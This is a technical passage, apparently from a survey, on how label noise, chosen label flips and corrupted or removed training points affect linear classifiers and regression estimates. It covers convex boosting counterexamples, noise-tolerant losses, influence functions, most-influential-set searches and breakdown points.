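Boosting methods such as AdaBoost build a weighted vote over many simple rules. The outputs of those rules act as features and the votes as weights, so boosting trains a linear classifier. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, built a data set of four points, all labelled +1, for a classifier with two features and no intercept:

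- one "large-margin" point at (1, 0);
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ);
- two "penalisers", both at (γ, −γ).

A rule that uses only the first feature classifies all four examples correctly, with a margin of γ. The theorem covers every loss that is convex and differentiable, never increases with the margin, has a negative slope at margin zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. Exponential and logistic loss both qualify. For each such loss and each flip rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a γ below 1/6 for which the classifier trained on the flipped data gets both penalisers wrong, so its accuracy is 50%.

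The theorem doesn't cover hinge loss because hinge loss has a kink, but it fails in the same way and the arithmetic is easier. With γ = 0.05, ten copies of each of the four points, and one label in ten flipped, 4 of the 40 labels are wrong. The weights (20, 0) give every correctly labelled point a margin of at least 1, but hinge training without a penalty returns (1, 3.8) instead.

| Group | Hinge loss under (20, 0) | Hinge loss under (1, 3.8) |
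|---|---|---|
| Large-margin points: 9 right labels, 1 wrong | 21 | 2 |
| Pullers: 9 right, 1 wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Penalisers: 18 right, 2 wrong | 4 | 22.24 |
| Total | 27 | 26.24 |
| Training labels contradicted | 4 | 20 |

Because the pullers and penalisers have small features, the first feature alone gives them a margin of 1 only if its weight is 20. On clean data, that weight gives zero loss. But a flipped large-margin point has a loss of 21 at that weight, because its loss rises by 1 for every unit of the first weight.

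Increasing the second weight raises the pullers' margin with less added loss than increasing the first. It raises that margin five times as fast as it lowers the penalisers' margins, and it doesn't affect the large-margin points. So training lowers the first weight and raises the second. The penalisers' margins become negative once the second weight exceeds the first. They end at −0.14, which gives each correctly labelled penaliser a loss of only 1.14.

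The minimisation succeeds, since (1, 3.8) has the lowest total loss. The failure comes from replacing the count of mistakes with a loss that depends on their size. Long and Servedio describe this as a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large ones.

A learner that minimised the number of mistakes would have chosen the correct rule. If a rule has true error e, it disagrees with a randomly flipped label with probability ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. This grows with e, so random flips do not change which rule makes the fewest mistakes on average. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the learning guarantees that follow from this, along with proofs that minimising the number of mistakes can be computationally hard.

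### How far the negative result reaches

The theorem picks γ after the flip rate is known, so it doesn't rule out that a fixed data set can tolerate some wrong labels. On the set with γ = 0.05, hinge loss classifies every clean point correctly until about 9.7% of the labels are wrong, and logistic loss does so until about 7.4%. At 10%, the logistic weights are (2.92, 3.54), which also misclassify the penalisers. For 1% of flips to defeat logistic loss, γ must be below roughly 0.0085. Long and Servedio leave open the possibility that convex boosting tolerates flips at a rate that depends on γ.

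They also show that two standard remedies, stopping boosting early and capping the sum of the absolute weights, can fail. For early stopping, they rotate the data set so that the bad solution lies exactly on one of the feature axes. Boosting changes one weight at a time, so it reaches that solution in the first round. For the cap, they use different data, with a slightly heavier point at (2γ, −γ) and a lighter one at (−γ, 2γ). If γ is small, the cap keeps all margins near zero, where the loss is almost a straight line, and training puts the whole weight on the first feature. This second construction is weaker evidence about the effect of label noise, because the same calculation without any flips gives the same bad rule.

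Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that the four points all have the label +1, so an intercept would solve the problem trivially. Adding the mirror image −x of each point x, with label −1, brings the failure back, because the signed points are the same as before and, by symmetry, the best intercept is zero.

Wrong labels can also break a classifier whose features take only the values +1 and −1. Long and Servedio generated 100 data sets, each with 21 such features and 4,000 examples, in the same proportions of large-margin points, pullers and penalisers. A majority vote of the features classifies every clean example correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped, the average training error after 100 rounds was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for mistakes.

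Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the linear rule rather than the convex loss. In the four-point example, a model that could score each location freely would, under logistic loss with 10% flips, give all three locations a margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and classify them all correctly. A linear rule cannot do that, because it must score the points (1, 0) and (0.05, −0.05) with the same two weights. Changing either the model or the loss is enough to repair this example, but anyone committed to a linear classifier can only change the loss or the labels.

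### Losses whose direction survives random flips

A point with margin m whose label flips with probability ρ has expected loss (1 − ρ)ℓ(m) + ρℓ(−m). If ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant C for every m, this becomes (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(m) + ρC, which ranks classifiers the same way as the clean loss when ρ < 1/2. The bounded sigmoid loss has this property, with C = 1. Among convex losses, only a straight line does, because ℓ(−m) = C − ℓ(m) must also be convex, which makes ℓ both convex and concave.

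Van Rooyen and colleagues therefore study the straight line ℓ(m) = 1 − m, which they name the unhinged loss, since it is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. It escapes the theorem of Long and Servedio because it has no lower limit. With the ridge penalty λ‖w‖², the trained weights are

w = (average signed point) / (2λ).

This classifier assigns an object to the class with the more similar average. In expectation, symmetric flips multiply the average signed point by 1 − 2ρ, which shortens w without changing its direction. In the 40-point set, the signed points sum to (11.5, 1.5) before the flips and (9.2, 1.2) after them, and both vectors classify every clean point correctly.

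Van Rooyen and colleagues trained on samples of 800 points from a version of the same data, over 125 trials. Hinge loss had an average error of 15% with 10% of labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped. The unhinged loss made no errors with up to 40% flipped, but its average error was 34% with 49% flipped.

Most ordinary losses behave almost like the unhinged loss under a strong enough ridge penalty, because the penalty keeps the weights so small that all margins stay near zero, where any smooth loss is nearly linear. For hinge loss the match is exact once λ is at least R²/2, where R is the length of the longest feature vector. In the earlier 100-point example, the hinge weight of 0.3/λ for λ above 0.3 is the same as the unhinged weight.

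Although distant points easily disturb squared loss, it is also immune to random flips, given enough data, for a different reason. Its weights are the inverse of the average x xᵀ times the average signed point. The first factor contains no labels, and random flips only rescale the second, so the weights keep their direction.

A loss that is unaffected by label flips can still misclassify clean data. On the clean four-point set with γ = 0.05, squared loss gives the weights (1.13, 2.10) and gets both penalisers wrong. If 90 signed points lie at (2, −1) and 10 at (−1, 2), the weights (1, 1) classify all of them correctly, but the average signed point, which the unhinged loss uses as its weights, gets the 10 wrong. On one of the real data sets van Rooyen and colleagues tried, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% without any flips, against 5% for hinge loss. Hinge loss was still slightly ahead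 at 10% flips and behind at 20%. The unhinged loss also doesn't protect against outliers, because one distant point can reverse the average.

The guarantees also assume symmetric flips and, mostly, unlimited data. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, drop both assumptions. Their method minimises the worst-case error probability over all distributions whose average signed features are close to those of the training set. This reduces to a linear program that maximises the average margin while keeping every score between −1/2 and 1/2, so no single point can have an extreme loss.

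If features lie between −1 and 1, mislabelling a fraction p of the data moves each average by at most 2p, whichever labels are wrong. The resulting bound on the extra error contains the term 2p‖w − w₀‖₁, where w₀ is the rule learned from unlimited clean data and ‖w − w₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The bound is therefore informative only when the weights are moderate. Good rules may need large weights when the classes differ by small amounts in each feature, as in the four-point set.

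### Cleaning the labels first

In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) strengthen the negative result. For any convex loss of the margin and any direction, they construct noisy data on which the best possible classifier is a linear rule along that direction, but training with that loss gives weights almost perpendicular to it. They also prove that when training uses the majority vote of m independent labels per object, the trained direction converges to the best one as m grows. This theorem requires that some linear rule predict the more probable label for every object, and that no object have two equally probable labels.

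A majority vote over a few labels per object may be enough. If annotators make random mistakes 10% of the time, the majority of three labels is wrong 2.8% of the time, which is well below the error rate that either hinge or logistic loss tolerates on the 40-point set. If they make mistakes 30% of the time, it takes 13 labels per object to get below the 7.4% that logistic loss tolerates. The vote removes only mistakes that annotators make independently, so if they all misread the same ambiguous photograph, the majority label is wrong too.

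### When someone chooses which labels to flip

The label flips so far were random, or nearly so. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip needs only one feature to break the classifier. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* gives an example. Suppose 95 points have signed value 0.05, and 5 wrongly labelled points far from the boundary have signed value −1. The signed values sum to 4.75 − 5 = −0.25, so any of the four convex losses reverses the rule and misclassifies the 95 points. The same construction works with any positive share of wrong labels if the correctly labelled points are moved closer to zero.

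A margin limits the damage from wrong labels. Suppose feature vectors have length at most 1, and some rule with weights no longer than B gives all but a fraction ν of the training points a margin of at least 1. That rule's scores lie between −B and B, so its average hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The trained rule's average loss is no higher, and each mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the trained rule makes mistakes on at most a fraction (B + 1)ν of the training points. With B = 10 and 1% wrong labels, this bound is 11%.

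No other convex loss can guarantee a much lower error than hinge loss. For each one, some data make the error at least half the hinge guarantee, or 5.5% here. The error grows faster with B under squared and exponential loss, but the lower bounds show this only for large B because their constants are loose. For squared hinge loss (squared loss set to zero beyond margin 1), the lower bound exceeds the hinge guarantee only when B is above about 131.

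The data behind these lower bounds are corrupted only by wrong labels. In the worst case, then, restricting the attacker to labels barely helps the learner, because the tolerable corruption rate is still on the order of the target error times the margin, as Long and Servedio later found for arbitrary bad points. Wrong labels can be less harmful than arbitrary bad points only if the clean features have some further property.

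### Why near-isotropic classes withstand chosen flips

Talwar identified such a property. Informally, the feature vectors have length at most 1, the two classes are near-isotropic and log-concave, and a linear rule separates them with a margin somewhat larger than 1/√d, where d is the number of features. Under these conditions, hinge training has negligible error on clean data even when an adversary flips a constant fraction of the labels. Near-isotropic means that a class spreads about equally in all directions. Log-concave means that the logarithm of its density is concave, so it has a single peak and light tails, like a normal distribution.

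The proof uses the same two conditions as the earlier result for arbitrary bad points. Most clean points must have many neighbours in a thin slab along every direction, and the sum of the bad points must be too short to balance the pull of those neighbours.

Near-isotropic classes satisfy the neighbour condition because their spread in any direction is about 1/√d, the same order as the slab's thickness. For a normal distribution and a margin of 3/√d, the slab extends 1.5 standard deviations to each side of the point. A slab around a point at the centre holds 87% of the data, and a slab around a point two standard deviations out still holds 31%.

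The condition on the sum distinguishes flipped labels from arbitrary points. Arbitrary points can all be placed to pull in the same direction, so the earlier result tolerates only a corrupted fraction of order γ. Points with flipped labels stay where the clean distribution put them, and most of each point's length lies in a direction unrelated to the others.

When d = 10,000, the spread in any direction is 0.01. An adversary who flips the 5% of labels whose points reach furthest along a chosen direction gets an average component of 0.0206 from each, about a fiftieth of what a freely placed point supplies. The neighbours' pull is also of order 0.01, so the classifier can tolerate a constant fraction of flips. Talwar's theorem does not give the value of that constant. It also requires a sample of at least order d, and its argument does not extend directly to kernel classifiers.

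Applying these conditions to the 40-point set shows why the negative results differ from this positive one. Long and Servedio's data are separable and bounded, and they have a margin. Half of the points share one location, so neighbours are plentiful. But the 18 correctly labelled penalisers have a total pull of at most 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 along the first feature, while the four flipped points add up to a vector of length 1.16, most of it from the one large-margin point. That point lies twenty times as far along the first feature as half of the data. Near-isotropic classes with light tails contain few such points, and the outcome depends more on this assumption about the clean features than on convexity or the number of wrong labels.

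The margin also matters, and Diochnos's survey shows why. If a learner minimises mistakes over a flexible class of rules, an adversary can choose a region holding a fraction ε of the data and flip just over half of the labels in it. The learner then gets the whole region wrong, although the adversary flipped little more than ε/2 of all the labels. Talwar's classifier can have an error far below the flip rate because a linear rule can't reverse its predictions in one region alone. To get one point wrong, it must give low margins to everything in the same slab. When the data has a margin and the slabs are dense, this raises the loss by more than the flipped labels can offset.

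*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) adapts the slab condition to rules that use few features, requiring dense slabs only along the weight vectors that such training can return. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) extends the condition to more than two classes. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) reweights the training points so that the effects of bad points cannot accumulate, even when those points are placed freely. This raises the tolerable fraction of bad points from order γ to a constant.

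## How well do these measures predict the effect of a realistic amount of corruption?

The influence function describes the effect of a vanishingly small amount of corruption, and the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corruption that can cause total failure. Someone who suspects that 1% of a training set is wrong needs to know the effect of that amount, such as how far the boundary tilts and how many extra errors follow.

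An earlier example shows how well the influence function alone predicts the effect of corruption. It has two features, no intercept, logistic loss and 1,000 clean signed points spread around (1, 0). One corrupted signed point at (−10, 10) tilts the weight vector by about 2.5 degrees. The table multiplies that figure by the number of corrupted points and compares the result with the tilt after refitting. The refits assume that the clean points match their population exactly. The clean error rate is 15.9%.

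| Points added at (−10, 10) | Share of all data | Extrapolated tilt | Refitted tilt | Refitted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 13° | 14° | 16.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 25° | 28° | 18.8% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 51° | 42° | 22.8% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 127° | 47° | about 25% |

At 1% corruption the extrapolation is off by about two degrees. At 5% it predicts a reversed classifier, while the real one has an error rate of about 25%. Once the boundary has turned by 45 degrees, it passes through the corrupted points. Beyond that they count as correctly classified and soon stop pulling on the boundary, but the extrapolation assumes that they keep pulling at full strength.

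The good result at 1% also depends on which quantity we extrapolate. With 10 added points, extrapolating each weight separately gives (0.50, 0.89), a tilt of 61 degrees, but the refitted weights are (1.21, 0.64). Extrapolating the angle directly does better, partly because two errors cancel.

### Summed influence and the Newton step

Most research on groups of points studies removal, where nobody has to guess what the bad points would look like. Let gᵢ be the gradient of point i's loss at the fitted weights, Hᵢ the curvature that point i contributes, and H the total curvature of the training objective. Adding up the influences of the points in a set T gives the estimate

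change in weights ≈ H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ, summed over T.

Newton's method offers an alternative. It approximates the objective by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current weights, and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. A single Newton step on the objective without T gives

change in weights ≈ (H − Σ Hᵢ)⁻¹ Σ gᵢ.

The two estimates differ only in the curvature they use. Summed influence uses the curvature of the full data set, while the Newton step first subtracts the removed points' contribution. With squared loss the objective is quadratic, so one Newton step is exact.

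In the 100-point example, the logistic fit has H = 16, and each of the 20 wrong points has a gradient of 0.8 and a curvature of 0.16. Removing k of them should therefore raise the weight by 0.05k according to summed influence, and by 0.05k × 100/(100 − k) according to the Newton step. For added points, the Newton step adds their curvature to H instead of subtracting it.

| Change to the 100 points | Summed influence | Newton step | Refitted |
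|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 5 wrong points | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Remove 10 wrong points | +0.50 | +0.56 | +0.69 |
| Remove 19 wrong points | +0.95 | +1.17 | +3.00 |
| Add 20 points at −1 | −1.00 | −0.83 | −0.69 |
| Add 60 points at −1 | −3.00 | −1.88 | −1.39 |

Both estimates understate the effect of the removals here and overstate that of the additions. When points are removed, the weight grows and the remaining points move onto the flatter part of the logistic curve, so the curvature falls by more than the Newton step accounts for. Adding points raises the curvature instead, as the single point at −30 did.

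The two estimates differ greatly when the removed points supply most of the curvature. Suppose the training set contains the 100 points and two more at −100. The fitted weight is −0.017, and the two outliers contribute about 2,580 of the total curvature of 2,605. Summed influence predicts that removing both raises the weight by 0.012, which leaves it negative. The Newton step predicts a rise of 1.22, and the true rise is 1.40.

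### How the errors grow

In 2017, Koh and Liang made influence estimates practical for large models with algorithms that avoid inverting the curvature matrix. In 2019, Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang tested these estimates on groups of points. According to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026), the 2019 study found that influence functions often capture the pattern of the changes but underestimate their size, and that the Newton step can be much more accurate on real data. Nobody had a good explanation for the difference.

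The older error bounds were no help because they hold only if the objective is strongly convex over all weight vectors, and the curvature of the logistic loss decays exponentially as the weights grow. Adding a ridge penalty of strength λ makes the objective strongly convex, but the resulting bound is proportional to 1/λ³. The best λ for prediction is typically of order d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of training points, so the bound can get worse as the data set grows.

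Rubinstein and Hopkins need strong curvature only near where the Newton step lands. In the 100-point example, the step for removing 10 wrong points lands at w = 1.942. The gradient of the remaining loss there is −1.29, and the curvature is at least 8.08 for every w between 1.942 and 2.2. The minimum must therefore lie within 1.29/8.08 = 0.16 of the landing point, and it is actually 0.14 away.

They then work out the size of the errors for unpenalized logistic regression with independent Gaussian features and k removed points. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the theorem requires k and d to be much smaller than √n.

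| Removed set | Error of the Newton step | Gap between summed influence and the Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Random | kd/n² | √(kd)·(k + d)/n² |
| Worst case | (k² + kd)/n² | (k² + √k·d^(3/2))/n² |

A rough calculation reproduces the rates for random sets of removed points. Each removed point has a gradient of length about √d in a nearly random direction, so the sum of k gradients has length about √(kd). The curvature is of order n, so the weights shift by about √(kd)/n. The Newton step ignores the change in curvature along the way, which is proportional to the shift, so its error is roughly the shift squared, or kd/n².

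Summed influence also leaves out the curvature lost when points are removed. Removing k of the n points takes away a share k/n of the curvature in every direction. Each point also supplies, on average, a share d/n of the curvature in its own direction, which is the direction of its gradient. Multiplying the shift by (k + d)/n gives the gap in the table.

When d is much larger than k, the gap exceeds the Newton step's error by a factor of about √(d/k), which is 10 with 400 features and 4 removed points. In a worst-case set, the gradients can point in similar directions, which adds k² to both columns. The rates then no longer separate the two methods once k exceeds d.

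The loss of curvature is clearest in least squares, where the exact effect of removing one point is the influence estimate divided by 1 minus the point's leverage. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) extends this formula to whole sets. A point's leverage is the largest share of the total curvature that it supplies in any direction, and the leverages of all points sum to the number of features, d. With 1,000 points and 200 features, the average leverage is 0.2, so the influence estimate for a point with average leverage is 20% too small.

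The Newton step needs a new matrix inverse for every set, which takes a lot of computation when there are many sets to evaluate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), also by Rubinstein and Hopkins, proposed adding up the one-point Newton steps instead. The result is still a simple sum, but it corrects for each point's leverage. The 2026 paper shows that this sum's worst-case accuracy is of the same order as the Newton step's, and that for random sets a further factor of n/(n − k) removes the remaining difference. In a simulation with 65,536 points and 512 features, and on film reviews represented by features from a language model, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled version were substantially more accurate than the other two measures when random points were removed. The simulation has too many features for the theorem to apply, so the pattern seems to hold beyond the theorem's conditions.

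### The few points that carry a conclusion

Removing random data points rarely does much damage. The greater concern is that the whole result may depend on a small, specific set of points. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) defines the most influential set as the set of at most a fraction α of the data whose removal changes the quantity of interest the most.

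In a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on household profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 changed it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result with the opposite sign.

Finding a small set of points whose removal flips a conclusion is impractical by brute force. There are more than a billion ways to remove 4 points from 400, and trying them all at one second per fit would take 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead compute each point's influence on the quantity of interest, sort the points by influence, and remove those at the top of the list. Refitting once without them gives the actual change, even if the influence approximation is poor. If the conclusion flips, it is fragile. Otherwise, removing another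 set of the same size might still flip it.

A precise estimate can be fragile, because its standard error shrinks as 1/√n but the effect of removing the worst 1% of the data does not shrink. If the influences are roughly normal, removing that 1% moves the estimate by about 0.0266 × √n standard errors, which is 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 points and 27 with a million. So a highly significant result can depend on 1% of the data, even when there are no outliers and the model is correct.

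Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, prove that least squares withstands the removal of any k of the n data points when k/n tends to zero, provided the data are independent, light-tailed and well spread in every direction. They also prove that least squares is not robust when k is proportional to n, as it is when a fixed 1% of the points are removed.

Their theorem suggests that the single microcredit household is unusual, and they traced two other fragile results from economics to features of the data. In one, many of the decisive points had outcomes 5 to 10 standard deviations above the mean, and some were more than 20 above. In the other, the decisive points came from a few countries and years, so they were highly correlated. With Huber's loss, reversing the first result required removing two to six times as many points, and reversing the second required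 removing over 50% more.

Logistic regression can be similarly fragile. The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a weighted logistic regression to people's votes between pairs of answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing a handful of votes can change the top of the ranking.

### Why sorting by influence can miss the set

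Sorting by influence fails when points hide one another's effects, which statisticians call masking. In the example with two outliers at −100, removing one raises the weight by only 0.009, because the other still keeps the weight below zero. Removing both raises it by 1.40.

The sorted list can also miss a reversal. In the original 100-point example, each correct point has an influence of 0.0125 on the logistic weight. Summing these influences predicts that removing all 80 correct points would lower the weight by 1.0, to 0.39. In fact, removing 60 brings it to zero, and removing one more reverses its sign.

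*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives natural-looking examples in which ranking points by influence fails for least squares. In one, 1,000 points follow a line of slope −1, and a single point lies at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). The distant point pulls the fitted slope to nearly +1, and the line passes so close to it that its residual and influence almost vanish. An ordinary point therefore ranks first, and removing it barely changes the slope.

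Computing the exact effect of removing each point solves this case but fails on an example from Huang and colleagues. They added 10 points near x = 25 to 1,000 points near zero with a slope of −1, which gave a fitted slope of 0.52. Removing the 10 points changes the slope to −0.99. Both methods that add up single-point effects selected a mix of the 10 points and ordinary ones for removal, and refitting without the selected points left the slope positive.

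A greedy search removes the most influential point, refits, and repeats. Each refit updates the curvature and reveals influential points that the removed point had masked. The version that used the exact effect of each removal was the only method to pass all of the tests, on both real and synthetic data. The only failures found were in artificial constructions.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a five-point example in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three, so a greedy search removes the wrong point first and never puts it back. The paper also gives a fast, exact method for finding the k points whose removal most changes a single least-squares coefficient. Removing a set S changes the coefficient by W/G, where W is the sum of x times the residual over S, and G is the sum of x² over the points that remain.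 For a guess η of the best ratio, the set that maximises W − ηG consists of the k points with the largest values of x·residual + ηx². The ratio for that set becomes the next guess, and the procedure reaches the best set after finitely many rounds.

The method is exact if the other features are regressed out before the removal and not again afterward. It doesn't carry over directly to logistic regression, which lacks the ratio the method relies on.

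These searches for a damaging set can certify that a data set is safe only if they are exact. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) gives an algorithm for proving that no set of a given size can change a least-squares conclusion. The algorithm produced useful guarantees for economic data sets with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of points.

Even computing the largest influence exactly doesn't show whether it is abnormal, because the most influential of many sets will look influential anyway. Konrad and Kuschnig's 2025 paper derives the distribution of the largest influence under ordinary sampling variation and uses it to test whether an observed influence is abnormally large. When the set size is fixed and the data are heavy-tailed, this distribution is also heavy-tailed, so even a very large influence may not be abnormal.

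### Removing points is weaker than replacing them

An attacker who can replace points in clean data can do everything that removing points can do, and more. For a classifier without an intercept, replacing a point with one whose features are all zero is the same as removing it, apart from a small change in the relative weight of any ridge penalty, because the new point's loss is the same for every w. But removal can only take away the influence of existing points. In the 100-point example, it takes 60 removals to bring the weight to zero, while a single replacement at −1,000 reverses its sign.

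The mean is also far more sensitive to replacement than to removal. Removing the largest 1% of a large normal sample lowers the mean by 0.027 standard deviations, whereas replacing one value can move it by any amount. A data set that passes a removal test may therefore still be highly vulnerable to poisoning.

Removal tests are more useful when the corruption is already in the data. If someone has added k bad points to a sample, one of the possible sets of k removals is exactly those points. So if an exact search over these sets finds no large change in the fit, the fit to the good points alone is close to the current one. Removal can't restore good points that the corruption replaced.

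### Thresholds between a small shift and total failure

The maxbias curve gives the largest shift that each contaminated fraction ε can cause, so it covers the whole range between the two classical measures. For estimators such as the median, its slope at zero is the largest absolute value of the influence function when contamination follows the mixture model, and the fraction at which it becomes infinite is the breakdown point. The two columns of true shifts in the earlier table for the median give points on two such curves.

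Maxbias curves usually describe an estimator in an idealised population, whereas the threshold breakdown point of Ke and Avella Medina applies to the data set at hand. It is the smallest fraction of points whose replacement can move an estimate by at least a chosen η, and it becomes the ordinary finite-sample breakdown point as η goes to infinity. Their m-sensitivity is the largest shift in the estimate that replacing m points can cause.

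For a one-dimensional location estimate with a convex loss, they give explicit formulas. Let ψ be the slope of the loss, θ̂ the estimate, and x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ the sorted data. The worst way to push the estimate upwards is to take the m smallest values and move them to plus infinity, where each pulls with the maximum strength ψ(∞). The estimate can then rise by η as long as

Σ ψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ̂ − η) + m·ψ(∞) ≥ 0, summed over i > m.

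The m-sensitivity is the largest η that satisfies this condition or its mirror image for downward shifts.

For the five values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a Huber loss whose slope ψ equals the residual, capped at −1 and 1, gives an estimate of 0. If one value (m = 1), the −2, is replaced by a very large one, the estimate shifts by η = 1. At that point the four remaining values contribute −1, −1, 0 and 1 and the replaced value contributes 1, so the total is zero. One replacement can shift the estimate by at most 1, two can shift it by at most 2, and three can shift it without limit. The threshold breakdown point is therefore 20% for shifts up to 1, 40% for shifts up to 2 and 60% beyond that. For the mean it is 20% for every shift, because ψ is unbounded.

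These quantities vary from sample to sample, and Ke and Avella Medina show how to compute confidence intervals for them by resampling. They apply the method to a blood-pressure trial with 10 men on calcium and 11 on a placebo. The original data gave no significant effect, but with Huber's loss, changing one observation can make the effect significant at the 5% level, though not at the 0.1% level.

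### A threshold for classifiers

In the 100-point example, adding 20 signed points at −1 halves the one-feature classifier's logistic weight, from ln 4 to ln 2. Those 20 points make up 16.7% of the enlarged data set. Bringing the weight to zero takes 60 added points, or 37.5%.

Suppose more generally that no added signed point can lie beyond −R. By convexity, the weight falls to v or below when the pull of the added points at v is at least as strong as that of the clean ones. The most harmful position is always −R, so k points suffice when

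kR/(1 + e^(−vR)) ≥ (80 − 20e^v)/(1 + e^v).

Halving the weight takes 9 points with R = 2, 3 with R = 5 and 2 with R = 10, between a quarter and a third of the number needed to bring it to zero. Without a limit on the features, a single point at −13.4 halves the weight. Under hinge loss, the weight stays at 1 until 60 points have been added at −1, so reducing it by any amount takes as many points as bringing it to zero.

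With one feature, halving the weight changes no decision, so a useful measure for classifiers has to concern the direction of the weight vector. One could measure the smallest corrupted fraction that can tilt the vector by 30 degrees. The angular breakdown point is the special case of 90 degrees. The features would need to be bounded, because otherwise one point can force a 90-degree tilt under the common convex losses, and the measure equals 1/n for every smaller angle too.

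With several features, the calculation would also need a replacement for sorting. On a line, the worst attack removes points from one end and adds them at the other. Points with several features have no such order, and the worst place for the bad points depends on how many there are. The points at (−10, 10) do serious damage at 1% of the data, but their effect levels off near 45 degrees, and an attacker who could corrupt more of the data would put them elsewhere. The calculation would have to search all weight vectors beyond the chosen angle and check, for each one, whether k permitted points can cancel the pull of the clean ones. If the attacker can replace points, it would also have to consider which good points to discard.

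Ke and Avella Medina leave estimators with several dimensions to future work and suggest robust linear regression as a starting point. For classification, an increase in the error rate might be a better threshold than an angle, since small tilts barely raise the error rate and the angle depends on the units of the features.

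## What do bounded losses, trimming and reweighting gain, and what do they cost?

One extreme point can reverse a classifier trained with hinge or logistic loss because the loss on that point grows without limit. The most direct remedy is to cap the loss at some value C, replacing ℓ(m) with min(C, ℓ(m)). A badly misclassified point then has loss C, however far out it lies.

### How many outliers a capped loss withstands

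Let L₊ be the lowest total loss on the clean points among rules less than 90 degrees from the reference direction, and L₋ the lowest among all other rules. Adding k outliers raises the total loss of the best correct-side rule by at most kC, and it lowers no rule's loss. The classifier therefore cannot break down as long as

L₊ + kC < L₋.

Zhao and colleagues prove the matching result for replaced points. The classifier withstands any m outliers exactly when the best correct-side rule still has the lowest training objective if each outlier adds C to its objective and nothing to those of the wrong-side rules. (A rule whose weights and intercept are all zero is an exception, since every outlier adds ℓ(0) to its objective.) For an unbounded loss, C is infinite, so the condition fails at the first outlier.

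In the 100-point example, hinge loss capped at 2 totals 40 on the clean data at w = 1. Adding k points at −1,000 raises that total to 40 + 2k. At w = −0.001, every added point has a margin of 1 and therefore no loss, so the total stays at 100.06. The rule reverses once 2k exceeds 60.06, so the attacker needs 31 added points. The table repeats the calculation for other caps.

| Cap on the hinge loss | Added points at −1,000 needed to reverse the rule | Share of all points |
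|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 11 | 9.9% |
| 3 | 21 | 17.4% |
| 2 | 31 | 23.7% |
| 1 | 61 | 37.9% |

A loss capped at 1 is close to a count of mistakes, so the attacker has to outnumber the clean majority. Sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, yet 31 far outliers reverse the classifier too. Its value at margin zero is only 0.5, so a tiny negative weight gives a total loss of 50 on the clean points, while the correct rule has a total loss of at least 20 + k.

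Zhao and colleagues also give a simpler guarantee. If δ is the gap (L₋ − L₊)/n and C is the cap on the loss, breakdown requires replacing at least nδ/(4C) points. For the cap of 2, δ is 0.6 and the bound is 7.5, so at least 8 points must be replaced. The true number is 21, because each replacement also removes a good point. Lowering the cap raises the guarantee only if the gap shrinks by a smaller proportion. Halving the whole loss function halves both δ and C, which leaves the guarantee unchanged, and a very flat loss can have both a small cap and a small gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the shape of the loss to maximise this guarantee.

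One test of sigmoid loss used measurements of 569 breast tumours, with 100 training points, 50 from each class. After 50 training labels were flipped at random, the test errors were 46.3% for logistic regression, 46.9% for AdaBoost and 44% for the support vector machine. Logistic regression and AdaBoost each broke down in 61% of the runs, the support vector machine in 48% and sigmoid loss in 8%.

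The 8% cannot come from the training labels alone. When half the labels are flipped at random, any method that treats the two labels alike must break down in at least half the runs on average, because of the same label symmetry that caps the angular breakdown point at 50%. The probable explanation is the separate tuning set of 100 points, which kept its correct labels. Choosing a penalty on clean labels can favour solutions that point the right way. The method would probably do worse if the tuning data contained the same errors as the training data.

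### Discarding a fixed share of the points

With the loss capped at C, training effectively either keeps a point, which adds its loss ℓ to the objective, or drops it, which adds a constant penalty C. Trimming removes this penalty and instead fixes the number of points dropped.

Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, work out exactly how much contamination a trimmed support vector machine can withstand. The user sets two fractions, μ < ν. For each candidate rule, training ranks the points from lowest to highest margin and ignores the lowest fraction μ. It chooses the rule that minimises half the squared length of the weights plus (ν − μ) times the average negative margin of the points ranked between μ and ν.

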